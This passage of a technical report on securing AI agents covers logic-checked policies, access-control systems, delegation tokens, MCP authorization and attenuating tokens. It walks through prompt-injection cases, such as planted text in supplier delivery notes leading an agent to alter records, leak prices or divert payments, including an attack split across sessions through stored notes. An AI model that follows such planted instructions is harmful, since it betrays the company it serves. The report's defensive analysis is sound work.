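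The planted text might also fool the drafting model into proposing a rule that allows the email. A logic solver therefore compares the old rules P with the proposed rules P′. The change goes through if P already allowed every call that P′ allows (P′ ⊆ P). Otherwise, it needs approval.

Mellafe Zuvic would reject this design, arguing that no part of a policy should come from a model's output, because the text that corrupts the call could also corrupt the rule. Progent's solver addresses part of this objection, since it stops a corrupted proposal from adding rights silently. A corrupted proposal can still lead to a request for more rights, and the outcome then depends on who decides whether to grant them. The manufacturer doesn't need to take that risk for reconciliation, where the task hardly changes and a person can write the rules once. The risk is harder to avoid for an assistant that gets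 a different task every hour.

Rules about tools have a practical weakness in a shared store, where several tools may reach the same record and each needs its own rule. Sharma and Grossman (2026), in *AC4A*, attach permissions to the records. A permission combines an operation with a place in a hierarchy, such as "read, June 2026" for a calendar. When the agent makes a call, the application translates the call's actual arguments into the permissions it needs. AC4A then works out, for each operation,

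remaining = needed − (granted₁ ∪ granted₂ ∪ …)

and allows the call only if nothing remains. In one demonstration, an agent with permission to read June could not read July or add an event on 29 June. The same permissions applied when the agent used the calendar's web page, where AC4A covered the forbidden parts of the screen before the agent saw them.

Sharma and Grossman tested AC4A on a game and a flight booking, so there are no figures for how often it fails. Its main weakness is the translation step. If an application reports that a call reads January when it also reads half of February, AC4A checks only the access to January. On web pages, anything unmapped stays visible.

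SEAgent, a system by Ji and colleagues, checks the path that led to a tool call. It applies mandatory access control, meaning that the agents can't change or opt out of the rules. With a language model's help, people label each tool, agent and database in advance by whether its content is trusted and how sensitive its operations are. As the agents work, SEAgent draws a graph of which tools, agents and databases have passed information to which others. One rule blocks any sensitive tool if an untrusted agent appears earlier in the path, which would have prevented the researchers' smart-lock attack from opening the front door.

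Another SEAgent rule blocks sensitive changes after an agent has read unfiltered text from outside. In the manufacturer's store, this would stop a delivery note from leading to a price change, even when a manager with full rights had started the task. It could also stop the internal agent from doing its job of reading an outsider's note and then writing to the store. The manufacturer would therefore have to label the "reconciled" mark as low-sensitivity and the supplier list as high-sensitivity. SEAgent also allows any call that no rule covers, so a forgotten rule leaves a gap, whereas Progent blocks such calls and the task fails.

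### What AgentDojo measures

Researchers often compare such defences on AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark that simulates four settings: banking, Slack, travel booking, and an office workspace with email and files. Each test pairs a user's harmless task with an attacker's goal and plants the attacker's instructions in something the agent reads. The benchmark reports the share of pairs in which the attacker's goal is met (the attack success rate) and the share of users' tasks that the agent completes (utility).

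| Defence | Attack success without it | Attack success with it |
|---|---|---|
| Progent, agent running GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| Progent, agent running Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.8% | 0.5% |
| SEAgent | 39.1% | 0% |

Utility must also be measured, because a defence that blocked every call would also score 0% on attacks. Shi and colleagues found that Progent kept utility at about the undefended level with GPT-4o. Ji and colleagues tested SEAgent on a different benchmark, API-Bank. It raised no false alarms on tasks with one or two tools, and false alarms on about 5% of tasks with three or more. With its memory component on, 68% of tool calls were correct, compared with 73% for an undefended agent. The drop was larger on two-tool tasks, from 74% to 50%.

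An AgentDojo score also reflects the model's strength, not only the defence's. Kodathala ran 20 banking pairs on each of two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and no attack succeeded even without a defence. The gateway blocked seven calls that would have helped the attacker, but it couldn't lower a success rate that was already zero. Its list of known payees stopped one legitimate payment to a new payee, and utility without an attack fell from 100% to 80%. *Bounded Agents* (2026) avoids depending on the model's resistance by simulating a model that the attacker fully controls. After the agent's first legitimate call, the test software inserts the attacker's call. This is a fairer test of an enforcement point, which is meant to work even when the model fails.

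Even an attack success rate of 0% may miss some harm. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that turns written company policies into rules on tool calls, and its evaluation compares AgentDojo's results with the calls that ran. In the Slack tests with a Llama model, AgentDojo counted 10.5% of attacks as successful, although no malicious change had gone through. In the banking tests it counted none, although some planted instructions had diverted payments to other payees on the user's approved list. In nine workspace tests, the agent also deleted things on the attacker's orders, and the score did not change.

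### Asking a person

A person can stop a call that breaks no written rule but makes no sense, such as removing a supplier during a reconciliation. This is why AppOmni recommended supervised approval after the ServiceNow test. The usual objection is that people stop reading approval requests when they see too many.

In Shi and colleagues' tests, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded when a person reviewed the starting rules and every proposed expansion. The 1.0% in the table comes from simulating a user who approves everything. The gap is small mainly because the drafting model rarely proposes a harmful expansion. The 1.0% therefore largely measures GPT-4o's judgement, which outside enforcement was supposed to make unnecessary. Refusing every expansion automatically was safer, but it would have prevented the agent with the to-do list from posting its summary.

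Progent reduces the number of decisions, since only 6% of rule changes on AgentDojo were expansions. That should help, but it's hard to know how much. One vendor reported that people approved 93% of its coding agent's requests, which could equally mean that they clicked without reading or that those requests were reasonable. A company could test this by mixing some bad requests in with the good ones and counting how many its staff catch.

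Reusing approvals also reduces how often the system has to ask the user. When a SEAgent rule calls for a decision, the user sees the path that triggered it and can refuse, allow the call once, or always allow that pattern, which adds a permanent rule for that exact path. It would be sensible for the manufacturer to always allow "read a delivery note, then mark it as reconciled", because a wrong mark is easy to undo, but always allowing "read a delivery note, then change the supplier list" would let an agent remove a supplier because of the next false note without anyone checking.

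Sharma and Grossman warn of the same problem in AC4A, where permissions last until someone removes them. A user might grant write access to a date so that the agent can move a meeting, and the agent could later use that access to delete a different one. They suggest permissions that expire after a single use, but leave open who should decide when. A reasonable compromise would let an approval cover repeated calls only for the same records, operation and task, and end it when the task ends. AC4A also has a mode called YOLO, in which a model grants any missing permission and the agent tries again. Sharma and Grossman say this mode offers no security beyond a log.

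### What rules cannot judge

Defenders of model-level safety can reasonably reply that software outside the model can't judge meaning. Kodathala concedes that a call to a permitted tool with permitted arguments always gets through. In one *NOMOS* test, a planted instruction led the agent to email the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named in the original request. The written policy didn't forbid this. A person would have seen the problem at once, and a good model might have too. Progent doesn't cover attacks that change only the agent's written answer, because they involve no tool call.

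Judging a request's meaning is still not enough by itself. Kodathala ran a content-safety classifier on the eight attack scenarios, and it flagged only four. The other four looked like ordinary requests and were harmful only because the person making them had no right to. A model can't tell that from the text. It needs a reliable record of who is asking, and once that record exists, a simple lookup works better than a model.

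The two approaches therefore cover different failures. For the internal agent, the division might look like this:

| Proposed action | What software can check | What a model can add |
|---|---|---|
| Read a competitor's price during a reconciliation | That the task never needs prices, so it blocks the call | Nothing |
| Email the supplier about a late delivery | The recipient's address | Whether the text gives away something about a competitor |
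| Mark a note for 400 brackets as reconciled | The right to set the mark, and the warehouse count if there is one | Whether 400 is plausible for this part |

If there is a warehouse count, the enforcement point can refuse the mark until the note's figure matches the count, however convincing the note is.

Where judgement is unavoidable, it helps to let the model add restrictions but not lift them. It could hold a suspicious email for a person to review, for example, but its approval should never allow a call that the rules forbid. If an outsider takes control of the model, the manufacturer loses a useful warning, but the outsider gains no rights that the rules didn't already give the agent.

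## How can an agent prove on whose behalf it acts?

An enforcement point must identify a caller before it can look up the caller's rights. The agent's software therefore has to present a credential, which is data that the knowledge base can verify without relying on the model's output.

### Impersonation and delegation

An agent impersonates a person when it uses that person's credentials, such as a password or a logged-in browser session. If the purchasing manager shares a password with the internal agent, the knowledge base can't distinguish the agent from the manager. It therefore can't give the agent fewer rights than the manager has, and it logs everything the agent does under the manager's name. To stop the agent, the manager has to change the password.

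Under delegation, the agent has its own identity, and its credential identifies both the agent and the person it works for. A borrowed password identifies only the person, while a service account identifies only the agent.

| Credential | Who the knowledge base sees | What it can't check |
|---|---|---|
| The manager's password | The manager | Whether an agent is acting, and within what limits |
| A service account | The agent | Whether the person behind the request has the right to make it |
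| A delegation token | The agent and the manager | Whether the agent is doing what the manager wants |

Impersonation can do harm even without an attacker. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) gives the example of an agent that logs in to a medical portal with a doctor's ordinary credentials. The portal opens the full patient record, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent can process only text, so it bases its diagnosis on the rest of the record, and the doctor overlooks its standard caveat. If the portal had identified the user as a text-only agent, it could have prompted a person to review the video.

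### What others should be able to verify

South and colleagues want anyone who deals with an agent to be able to verify that:

- the caller is an AI agent
- it acts on behalf of a specific person
- it has permission to perform specific actions.

If the manufacturer's store can identify the caller as an agent, it could apply stricter rules than it does to staff, such as a ban on changing the approved-supplier list. If it can also identify the purchasing manager as the person the agent acts for, it can look up the manager's rights, and investigators would know whom to ask if something goes wrong. The specific permissions keep the agent from using all of the manager's rights.

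Proof also matters legally. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a company can be responsible for acts that an outsider reasonably believed its representative was authorized to perform. South and colleagues cite a case in which Air Canada denied liability for what its chatbot had told a customer, and lost. They argue that verifiable delegation would let outsiders check an agent's authority instead of judging by appearances.

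### From sign-in to record

Their design builds on two standards that many websites already use. OpenID Connect lets one service confirm a user's identity to another, and OAuth, which MiniScope also uses, covers what an application may do for that user. For the internal agent, the process would go like this:

1. The purchasing manager signs in to the company's identity provider, the service that manages staff accounts. It issues an ID token, a signed record of who signed in.
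2. The manager registers the agent with the provider, or the agent's vendor does this automatically. The agent gets its own ID token, which may also describe its capabilities and limitations.
3. The manager approves a set of permissions and signs a delegation token. This token refers to both ID tokens and sets an expiry time, and it can include an address where others can check whether the manager has revoked it.
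4. The agent's software presents the delegation token when it asks for a record.
5. The knowledge base verifies the signatures and limits, and the enforcement point then decides whether to allow the operation.

Ordinary OAuth differs at the third step, where an authorisation server issues an access token after the manager approves the request, so the manager never has to handle signing keys. The example below follows this more common arrangement. South and colleagues present a design and use cases for it but don't measure how well it works.

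### An example token

The main contents of an access token for the reconciliation task might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "manufacturer-sign-in",
  "sub": "purchasing-manager-17",
  "act": { "sub": "internal-agent-3" },
  "scope": "specs:read notes:read notes:reconcile",
  "aud": "manufacturer-knowledge-base",
  "exp": 1796655600
}
```

| Field | Meaning | What the knowledge base does with it |
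|---|---|---|
| iss (issuer) | The server that issued the token | Finds that server's public key and checks the signature |
| sub (subject) | The person who delegated | Looks up the manager's rights |
| act (actor) | The agent using the token | Looks up the agent's rights and records its name in the log |
| scope | The permitted operations | Refuses anything else |
| aud (audience) | The service the token is for | Rejects a token meant for another service |
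| exp (expiry) | 15:00 UTC on 7 December 2026, in seconds since the start of 1970 | Rejects the token from then on |

The issuer signs these fields, so the agent can't add a permission without invalidating the signature. A planted request for a competitor's price would fail because the scope doesn't include prices.

An ordinary access token works for whoever holds it, so a thief could use a copy until it expires. This is a reason to keep expiry times short and tokens out of the model's input. A stricter kind of token works only with a secret key that stays with the agent's software.

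### Passing a task to another agent

Suppose the internal agent asks the stock agent to check a delivery against the warehouse database. It shouldn't simply hand over its own token, which is meant for a different service and identifies the wrong agent. Token exchange, an OAuth standard published in 2020 as RFC 8693, provides a way to get a new one. The stock agent's software sends the authorisation server:

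- the token it received, which shows whose authority the request relies on
- a token that proves its own identity
- the service it wants to reach and the permissions it needs.

If the company's policy allows the request, the server issues a token for the warehouse database. It can also reduce the permissions at this point, which matters more as chains grow longer. The new token can record the chain by placing one actor inside another:

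```json
{
  "sub": "purchasing-manager-17",
  "act": {
    "sub": "stock-agent-2",
    "act": { "sub": "internal-agent-3" }
  }
}
```

The outermost actor is the agent now making the request, and the actor nested inside it is the agent that passed on the task. An investigator can follow the chain back to the manager.

Under RFC 8693, though, the service that receives the token must base its access decision on the top-level fields and the current actor, and treat earlier actors in the chain as information only. The service therefore can't rely on the nested fields alone to enforce SEAgent's rule against sensitive operations after an untrusted agent has taken part. The authorisation server would have to apply such a rule before it issues the token.

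The standard also allows an exchange to produce a token with no actor field, which amounts to impersonation. A company that uses token exchange may therefore still have no record of its agents in its logs.

### What the OpenID Foundation's white paper recommends

South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the foundation that maintains OpenID Connect, recommends replacing impersonation with delegation. It notes that services today often log an agent's call as though the user had made it. It also recommends that companies:

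- use established standards such as OAuth instead of inventing their own
- leave sign-in and authorisation decisions to a dedicated server instead of building them into each tool
- create and remove agents' accounts through the same automated process as employees' accounts
- record both the person and the agent in logs
- match an agent's permissions to those of the people who will see its output.

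The last recommendation matters most for shared knowledge. Suppose the purchasing manager asks the internal agent a question in a chat channel that the supplier's staff can also read. The token correctly identifies the manager, who may see contract prices, but the supplier would also see any prices in the answer. The agent should answer using only information that everyone in the channel may read. OAuth and OpenID Connect assume a single authorising user, and according to South's white paper, no popular protocol supports an agent shared by people with different rights.

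According to the white paper, existing standards work well when an agent uses several tools inside one company while its user is present. They work less well when an agent crosses between organisations or runs for hours after its user has left. For agents that run unattended, the white paper suggests an existing protocol that sends an approval request to the user's own device and lets the agent continue other work while it waits. Agents that operate a web browser remain a problem because websites can hardly distinguish their clicks from the user's.

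### What the Model Context Protocol requires

Many agents reach knowledge bases through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), so its rules affect how much of this companies adopt. Its original design included no authentication. Dhamsania (2026) warns in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* that older servers may not have kept up with later changes. The current version dates from 28 July 2026, and the Model Context Protocol roadmap targets 30 March 2027 for the next.

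Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes how an agent's software, the client, connects to a protected server over the web:

1. The client sends a request without a token. The server refuses and tells the client where to get one, and should also list the scopes the request needs.
2. The client asks the authorisation server for a token and must specify which MCP server it is for.
3. The user approves the request in a browser.
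4. The client attaches the token to every request. The MCP server must reject any token that the authorisation server issued for a different service.
5. If a later operation needs more permissions, the server should refuse it and list them, so that the client can ask for a new token.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids servers from forwarding a client's token to another service. Without that rule and the audience check, a dishonest server could use the client's token to open the manufacturer's price database. A server that needs data from another service must get a separate token. The guidance also recommends short-lived tokens.

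The July version added a check on the authorisation server. If the server's reply identifies its sender, the client must confirm that the sender is the server it meant to use. This prevents a malicious authorisation server from obtaining a login code issued by an honest one (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, counts six such refinements and notes that all apply ideas long familiar from OAuth.

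These are sound rules for handling tokens, but they don't fully cover what South and colleagues want others to be able to verify:

| What others should be able to verify | What MCP's rules provide |
|---|---|
| The caller is an AI agent | No requirement. The client has an identifier, but it belongs to the application, and several agents may run in the same one |
| It acts for a specific person | Yes if a user approved the request, but a client may also act in its own name |
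| It has specific permissions | Yes, as finely as the server's scopes divide them |

Authorisation is also optional. A server that runs on the user's own computer should instead take its credentials from the local environment. If those are the user's personal keys, the agent is again impersonating the user.

Two MCP rules about scopes also work against least privilege. If the server doesn't specify which scopes a request needs, the client should ask for every scope the server advertises. The advertised list is meant to contain only what basic use requires, but a careless developer could include everything. When a client asks for more access, it should also request its earlier scopes again so that it doesn't lose them. If the internal agent once needs a contract record to identify an unfamiliar part, it will therefore keep requesting access to contracts later. The manufacturer can configure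 its authorisation server to grant less than the client requests, or to drop the extra permission after a few minutes.

A newer extension lets employers, rather than individual users, decide which services a client can access (Carleton, 2026, *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*). An employee signs in once, and the client receives a signed identity assertion from the company's identity provider. The client exchanges this for an access token at each service that an administrator has enabled, without asking the employee again. The company can set policy and audit access in one place, and employees are less likely to connect a personal account to a work tool by mistake. But access follows the employee's groups and roles, which cover a whole job. An agent that only reconciles deliveries needs much less access, so the manufacturer still has to add limits for that task.

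### Why a valid token isn't enough

A delegation token proves that the delegator gave the agent certain permissions, but not that the agent is using them as the delegator wants. In the ServiceNow test, an administrator had started the task, so a token identifying both the administrator and the agent would have been accurate. The attack would still have worked if the token had allowed the agent to copy the protected ticket. The identities in the token help investigators afterwards, but only the limits on its permissions can prevent the copying.

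A token also doesn't record what the agent has already done with it. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent with permission to buy one item. Its order goes through, but the confirmation doesn't arrive in time, so it orders again. Both orders carry a valid token, yet the second exceeds what the user allowed. Online shops can prevent this by giving each order an identifier that stays the same when the software retries. The identifier is less reliable with an agent, which may respond to a timeout by splitting the order or switching to another tool, so the second attempt no longer matches the first.

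Someone therefore has to record what each grant has already been used for, including operations whose outcome is unknown. Revoking the token would stop another attempt, but it wouldn't cancel an order the shop had already received.

### How a restriction gets lost

Sometimes the token allows more than the user approved. In another of Zhou and Zhang's examples, a user lets an agent send one particular summary, and only to Alice. The system records this policy correctly but issues a token with a general permission to send mail. The mail service confirms that the token is genuine and sends whatever the agent asks. Each component follows its own rules, but none of them enforces the user's limits on the content and the recipient.

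| Email | Approved policy | General mail token | Token plus a check of content and recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary S to Alice | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Summary S to Bob | forbidden | **allowed** | blocked |
| Contract prices to Alice | forbidden | **allowed** | blocked |

Zhou and Zhang state the general condition as

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

Here P is the approved policy, and M(P) is the set of credentials and enforcement rules that implement it. E(M(P)) is everything those controls let the agent do, and α describes those effects in the policy's terms. ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects the policy allows. So the policy must allow everything the controls allow. The general mail token fails because it lets the agent send S to Bob, which the policy doesn't allow.

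The example token for reconciliation fails in the same way. The narrow version of the internal agent's rights covered only this week's delivery notes, but the scope "notes:reconcile" has no date limit, so the token would let the agent mark a note from last year.

Blocking every email would satisfy the condition too, so a company also has to check that its controls still let the agent do its job.

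One fix is to put the missing limits into the token. Rich Authorization Requests, a 2023 OAuth extension, lets a token carry structured details such as a recipient or a date range. This works only if the mail service enforces those details. Otherwise, an enforcement point has to check the message before it reaches the service.

An approval can cover the exact content of a single important action. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) describe their company's payment system in *Provable Authority*. The system ties each approval to a hash, a short code computed from all the details of the transaction. If the agent changes the payee or the amount, the code no longer matches and the payment fails. The same method could tie an approval to the text of S and the recipient's address, but it would be impractical for a task with hundreds of small changes.

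Software can check Zhou and Zhang's condition automatically, but only if the policy and each tool's effects are written in a suitably restricted formal language. The descriptions of effects must also be complete, and the tools must be unable to act outside the monitored routes. A tool's effects can also change and go beyond the policy while its name and inputs stay the same, for example if a mail tool starts sending copies to an outside analytics service. Zhou and Zhang suggest that each tool come with a description of what it can read, send and change. Developers would have to keep these descriptions up to date.

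A restriction can also disappear earlier, when someone turns a person's wishes into a policy. South and colleagues propose that a language model translate plain instructions into structured rules for the user to review. They acknowledge that planted text could make these rules too broad, the same risk as with Progent's drafted rules. If the manager overlooks this, every later component could enforce the rules correctly and still allow something the manager never wanted.

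### The privacy cost

Linking every action to a person helps investigators but also makes people easier to track. South and colleagues warn that an identity provider that handles all of an agent's sign-ins can see which services it uses and when. If those services share their logs, someone could build a detailed profile of the user. An agent that handles someone's travel, health appointments and shopping could reveal more about that person than any single website does.

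The simplest protection is to give each service a different identifier for the same person, so that services can't easily combine their records, though the provider can still connect the identifiers. Verifiable credentials, which are signed statements that the user or agent holds and presents directly, can avoid this because the provider doesn't have to take part in each use. They can also reveal only the facts a service needs. Cryptographic methods called zero-knowledge proofs can even show, for example, that an agent has permission to read medical data without revealing whose agent it is. South and colleagues expect many companies to combine verifiable credentials with OpenID Connect because it has more mature software for revoking tokens and limiting them to one service.

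Different parties also need to know different things. The manufacturer's log should identify the purchasing manager, because someone may need to ask why an agent marked a short delivery as complete. The supplier only needs to know that the agent represents the manufacturer and may confirm deliveries. The manufacturer could give the supplier a pseudonym for the manager and keep a record of whom it refers to, so that it could identify the manager if the companies later disagreed about a delivery.

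## How can authority shrink as one agent delegates to another?

If the internal agent gives the stock agent all of its rights, and the stock agent passes them all on to a helper, an attacker who takes over the helper will have every right the internal agent had. An accurate log of every agent that handled the task, and the person they all worked for, would not prevent this.

*Bounded Agents* distinguishes recording a delegation chain from attenuation. Attenuation means narrowing authority each time an agent passes it on, so that no recipient holds more than the giver. Token exchange can record the chain, and the authorisation server can cut permissions at each step. But the token exchange standard doesn't specify how much to cut, and a server that cuts nothing still complies.

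### Restrictions that later holders can't remove

With token exchange, an agent also has to contact the authorisation server whenever it delegates. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduces a token whose authority the holder can narrow without contacting any server.

A macaroon contains an identifier, a list of restrictions and one signature. The signature comes from HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and some text into a short code. Nobody can compute the code without the key, or work out the key from the code. The knowledge base keeps a root key K and starts with

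s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

Anyone who adds a restriction c then uses the current signature as the key for the next one:

new signature = HMAC(current signature, c)

Only the newest signature travels with the token. Here is a chain with three hand-overs:

| Hand-over | Restriction added | Signature passed on | What the recipient can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge base to internal agent | c₁: this week's delivery notes | s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁) | Read and change this week's notes |
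| Internal agent to stock agent | c₂: read only | s₂ = HMAC(s₁, c₂) | Read this week's notes |
| Stock agent to counting helper | c₃: note 512, before 15:00 | s₃ = HMAC(s₂, c₃) | Read note 512 until 15:00 |

Suppose the helper deletes c₃ to get at the other notes. The knowledge base recomputes the chain from K using the two remaining restrictions and gets s₂. The helper has only s₃, which doesn't match, and can't compute s₂ from it. Adding a looser restriction such as "any note" doesn't help either, because a request must satisfy every restriction on the list.

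The stock agent could still give the helper its own token unchanged, because macaroons let a holder narrow a token but don't force it to. An agent under an attacker's control has no reason to narrow it. Macaroons guarantee only that the stock agent can't give the helper more authority than it has.

Checking a macaroon requires the root key, and anyone with that key can also forge macaroons. This doesn't matter while the manufacturer's knowledge base checks its own tokens. If the supplier's delivery system had to check them too, the manufacturer would have to share the root key, which would let the supplier forge them.

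Biscuit, a token format developed as an Eclipse Foundation project, solves this with public-key signatures. A token stores restrictions in blocks, and each block's signature covers its content and the public key for the next block. According to Biscuit's documentation, any application with the root public key can verify a token, and changing or removing a block makes verification fail. A holder can still add a block offline, as with a macaroon.

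*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) builds an identity protocol for agents on top of Biscuit. In one example, a research task starts with permission to use any tool and spend $5.00. The orchestrator allows a research agent to search, browse and spend up to $0.50. The research agent then allows a short-lived helper only to search and spend up to $0.10. Each agent must also record why it is delegating, and the helper can add a signed report of the result and its cost.

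In Prakash's tests, AIP rejected all 600 attempts, which were six attacks run 100 times each. The repeats add little evidence because signature checks give the same answer every time. The checks took about 2 milliseconds of a 2.7-second task, so speed is no reason to leave them out. Prakash acknowledges that AIP doesn't stop an agent from using a permitted tool for a harmful purpose.

### Computing a narrower scope

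In *Bounded Agents*, software outside the model does the narrowing, so it doesn't depend on an agent's cooperation. A scope S = (R, A, D, X) has four parts:

- R, the permitted resources
- A, the permitted types of action
- D, the permitted classes of data
- X, the pairs of actions that nobody may combine in one session.

When one agent delegates to another, the software combines the giver's scope with the scope of the recipient's role:

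S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

Each delegation keeps only the permissions found in both scopes (their intersection, ∩) and every ban found in either (their union, ∪). Further delegation can therefore neither add permissions nor remove bans.

Suppose the purchasing manager asks the internal agent to review contract prices and chase late deliveries. The internal agent reads the prices itself and delegates the letters about late deliveries to a correspondence sub-agent, which also handles staff calendars for other tasks.

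| Part | Internal agent | Correspondence agent's role | Correspondence agent's scope for this task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | delivery notes, contract prices, supplier mailbox | delivery notes, supplier mailbox, staff calendars | delivery notes, supplier mailbox |
| Actions | read notes, read prices, message outside | read notes, read calendars, message outside | read notes, message outside |
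| Data classes | ordinary, confidential | ordinary | ordinary |
| Prohibited combinations | read prices + message outside | read calendars + message outside | both |

The correspondence agent loses the calendars because the internal agent never had them, and it doesn't gain the prices because its role excludes them.

The correspondence agent can't read prices, but it still inherits the ban on reading prices and then messaging outside. The ban matters because the software keeps one history for the whole session. If the internal agent has already read a competitor's price and included it in its request for a letter, the inherited ban stops the letter. *Bounded Agents* treats leftover bans like this as having no effect, which would be true if the software checked only the correspondence agent's own actions.

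### Why a banned combination needs a history

The software enforces that ban as follows:

1. The internal agent asks to read the contract prices. Nothing in the history conflicts with this, so the software allows it and records "read prices".
2. The internal agent asks the correspondence agent to write to the supplier about a late delivery.
3. The correspondence agent tries to send the letter. Its scope allows messages outside, but the history contains "read prices", so the software refuses.

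A check of the third step alone would show only a permitted agent taking a permitted action. Ordinary access tokens have this weakness because a token can allow an agent to read prices and to send email, but can't forbid it from doing both.

The software also blocks harmless letters, because it doesn't check whether a letter contains a price. The ban on a pair also applies in either order. If the correspondence agent sent the letters first, the internal agent couldn't read the prices afterwards, even though no price could have leaked. The manager could get around this by running the two jobs in separate sessions.

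*Bounded Agents* also supports bans on ordered sequences of actions. These can catch indirect leaks even when no two of the steps are suspicious by themselves. For example, an agent might read a confidential record, copy it into another record and send that copy to a colleague.

### Two theorems and their conditions

The first theorem, Blast Radius Monotonicity, limits the damage an agent can do after an attacker takes it over. Each resource r has a score, blast(r), from 0 to 1 for how much harm its misuse could cause. Each agent p has a ceiling β_max(p), from which the software subtracts what the session has already used, β_used(p). The agent's blast radius is the set of resources in its scope whose scores fit within the remainder:

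BR(p) = { r ∈ R(p) : blast(r) ≤ β_max(p) − β_used(p) }

The theorem states that BR(pᵢ) ⊆ BR(pᵢ₋₁), meaning that an agent's blast radius contains nothing outside that of the agent that delegated to it. It assumes that:

- scopes narrow by the rule above
- ceilings never rise along the chain
- each agent inherits the amount already used
- every agent uses the same scores.

By default, the ceiling falls by 30% at each hand-over. If the manager starts with 1, the internal agent gets 0.7 and the correspondence agent 0.49. In the paper's illustrative scores, a shared team document counts as 0.40 and a customer's personal record as 0.72. The correspondence agent could open the document only if the session had used no more than 0.09, and it could never open the customer record.

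Under the theorem, a sub-agent's blast radius can't exceed its delegator's, but the two are equal if the sub-agent's role covers everything and its ceiling stays the same. The theorem covers only delegation, not influence through the shared store, which is how the supplier's false delivery note got a rival removed from the approved-supplier list.

Composition Soundness, the other theorem, concerns the banned pairs. Suppose every forbidden outcome requires at least one particular pair of actions, and X contains such a pair for each outcome. Then no sequence of allowed actions can produce a forbidden outcome, because the software refuses whichever action of the pair comes second when it finds the other in the history.

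This holds only if the software decides on one action at a time. Otherwise, one sub-agent could read prices just as another sent a message, and both checks would find an empty history. X must also stay fixed during the session. A task can lift a ban by explicitly authorising both actions, but only before the session starts.

The hardest condition to meet is that X covers every forbidden outcome, because somebody has to think of them all. In one test, removing a single pair from X raised the success rate of data theft from 0% to 39.9%.

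### What the tests found

*Bounded Agents* tested the rules on AgentDojo with a simulated model under the attacker's full control. It also checked whether the rules blocked the attacker's tool in InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 prepared attacks.

| Attack | Success without the rules | Success with the rules |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: sending data or money out | 75–100%, depending on the setting | 0% |
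| AgentDojo: manipulating records | 90.5% | 12.1% |
| AgentDojo: destroying records | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| InjecAgent: stealing data (544 cases) | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent: direct harm (510 cases) | 100% | 60.4% |

The rules work best against data theft because it usually takes two steps, getting the data and sending it out. Most of the direct-harm attacks got through because they needed only one action, which the agent had permission to take. Of the 18 AgentDojo attacks that got through, 12 created a calendar entry during a task that already allowed the agent to write. Stopping these attacks requires checking the values in each call.

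The agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 also completed fewer of its users' tasks. Utility was 8.6 percentage points lower when a simulated person approved the high-impact actions, and 13.9 points lower when the software refused them all.

The developer wrote separate rules for each AgentDojo setting, including seven pairs and eight ordered sequences for the office workspace, and corrected unworkable rules before the final runs. The 0% results therefore show what well-fitted rules can do, but a company writing rules for its own store might miss a pair. Progent with hand-written rules also reached 0% in a side-by-side comparison, with about the same utility. So the evidence supports enforcement outside the model in general more strongly than it supports this particular algebra over the alternatives.

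### When the store outlives the session

*Bounded Agents* assumes that attackers can't operate across sessions. That is a poor assumption for a shared knowledge base, which exists to carry information from one session to the next. Suppose the supplier has planted text in a delivery note:

1. On Monday, the internal agent reads the note during a price review. The text leads it to save the competitors' prices in a general note about brackets. The history contains "read prices" and "write note", which nobody has banned together.
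2. On Thursday, another task starts with an empty history. The agent reads the general note and includes its contents in a letter to the supplier. The history contains "read notes" and "message outside", which nobody has banned together either.

One of the 24 attack variants in the paper's own tests was split across two sessions in this way. It was the only one to get through, and the paper lists it as a known limitation. The supplier doesn't have to do anything on Thursday, because the stored entry is enough to carry out the attack, as poisoned entries were in later sessions of the MemoryDojo experiment.

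One fix is to ban reading prices and writing notes in the same session, but then the internal agent couldn't save its review. A better fix would have separate permissions for writing ordinary notes and confidential notes, and ban only ordinary notes after the agent reads a price. The software would also have to treat reading a confidential note like reading a price. It would then block Thursday's letter, provided that every note is classified correctly. Making a session last for months would also preserve the history, but a single look at the prices would then block all letters to suppliers for the rest of the session.

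An agent can also leak data through a shared store without sending a message, as in the ServiceNow test. If the supplier can read the delivery notes it filed, the manufacturer has to classify writing to those notes as "message outside". In Agent Security Bench, 60 of 200 stealthy attacks succeeded because the test had classified two data-export tools as writing instead of sending.

### AGENTCAP's delegated tokens

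Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, issue a separate short-lived token for each approved action. An agent can delegate a token within the same session if the new one satisfies

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

When one agent delegates to another, the action a and resource r stay the same. The number of calls b can't increase, and the expiry time e can't be later. The number of further hand-overs d must decrease each time, so every chain of delegation ends.

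An agent can't change the resource a token covers, so it can't turn a token for reading delivery notes into one for reading only note 512. It can narrow a helper's access by choosing which tokens to pass on, but only as finely as the policy divides the store.

AGENTCAP also rejects a sensitive value, such as a payment recipient, if it appears only in untrusted content. On AgentDojo, its checks reduced attack success from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o and from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4. With GPT-5.4, utility barely changed under attack but fell by 7.2 points on tasks without an attack.

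Its policies can forbid an agent from holding two kinds of token at the same time. This may be weaker than a ban based on the agent's history, because a sample token lasts 30 seconds, while a price the model has read stays in its input for much longer. If the software stops counting expired tokens, the agent could wait for its price token to expire and then ask for permission to message the supplier. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao leave memory that persists between sessions to future work.

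### What common frameworks provide by default

Developers usually build multi-agent systems with an existing framework, so its defaults matter. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, checked three frameworks (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) and MCP against eight requirements. They ran a scripted agent in LangGraph, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read MCP's specification.

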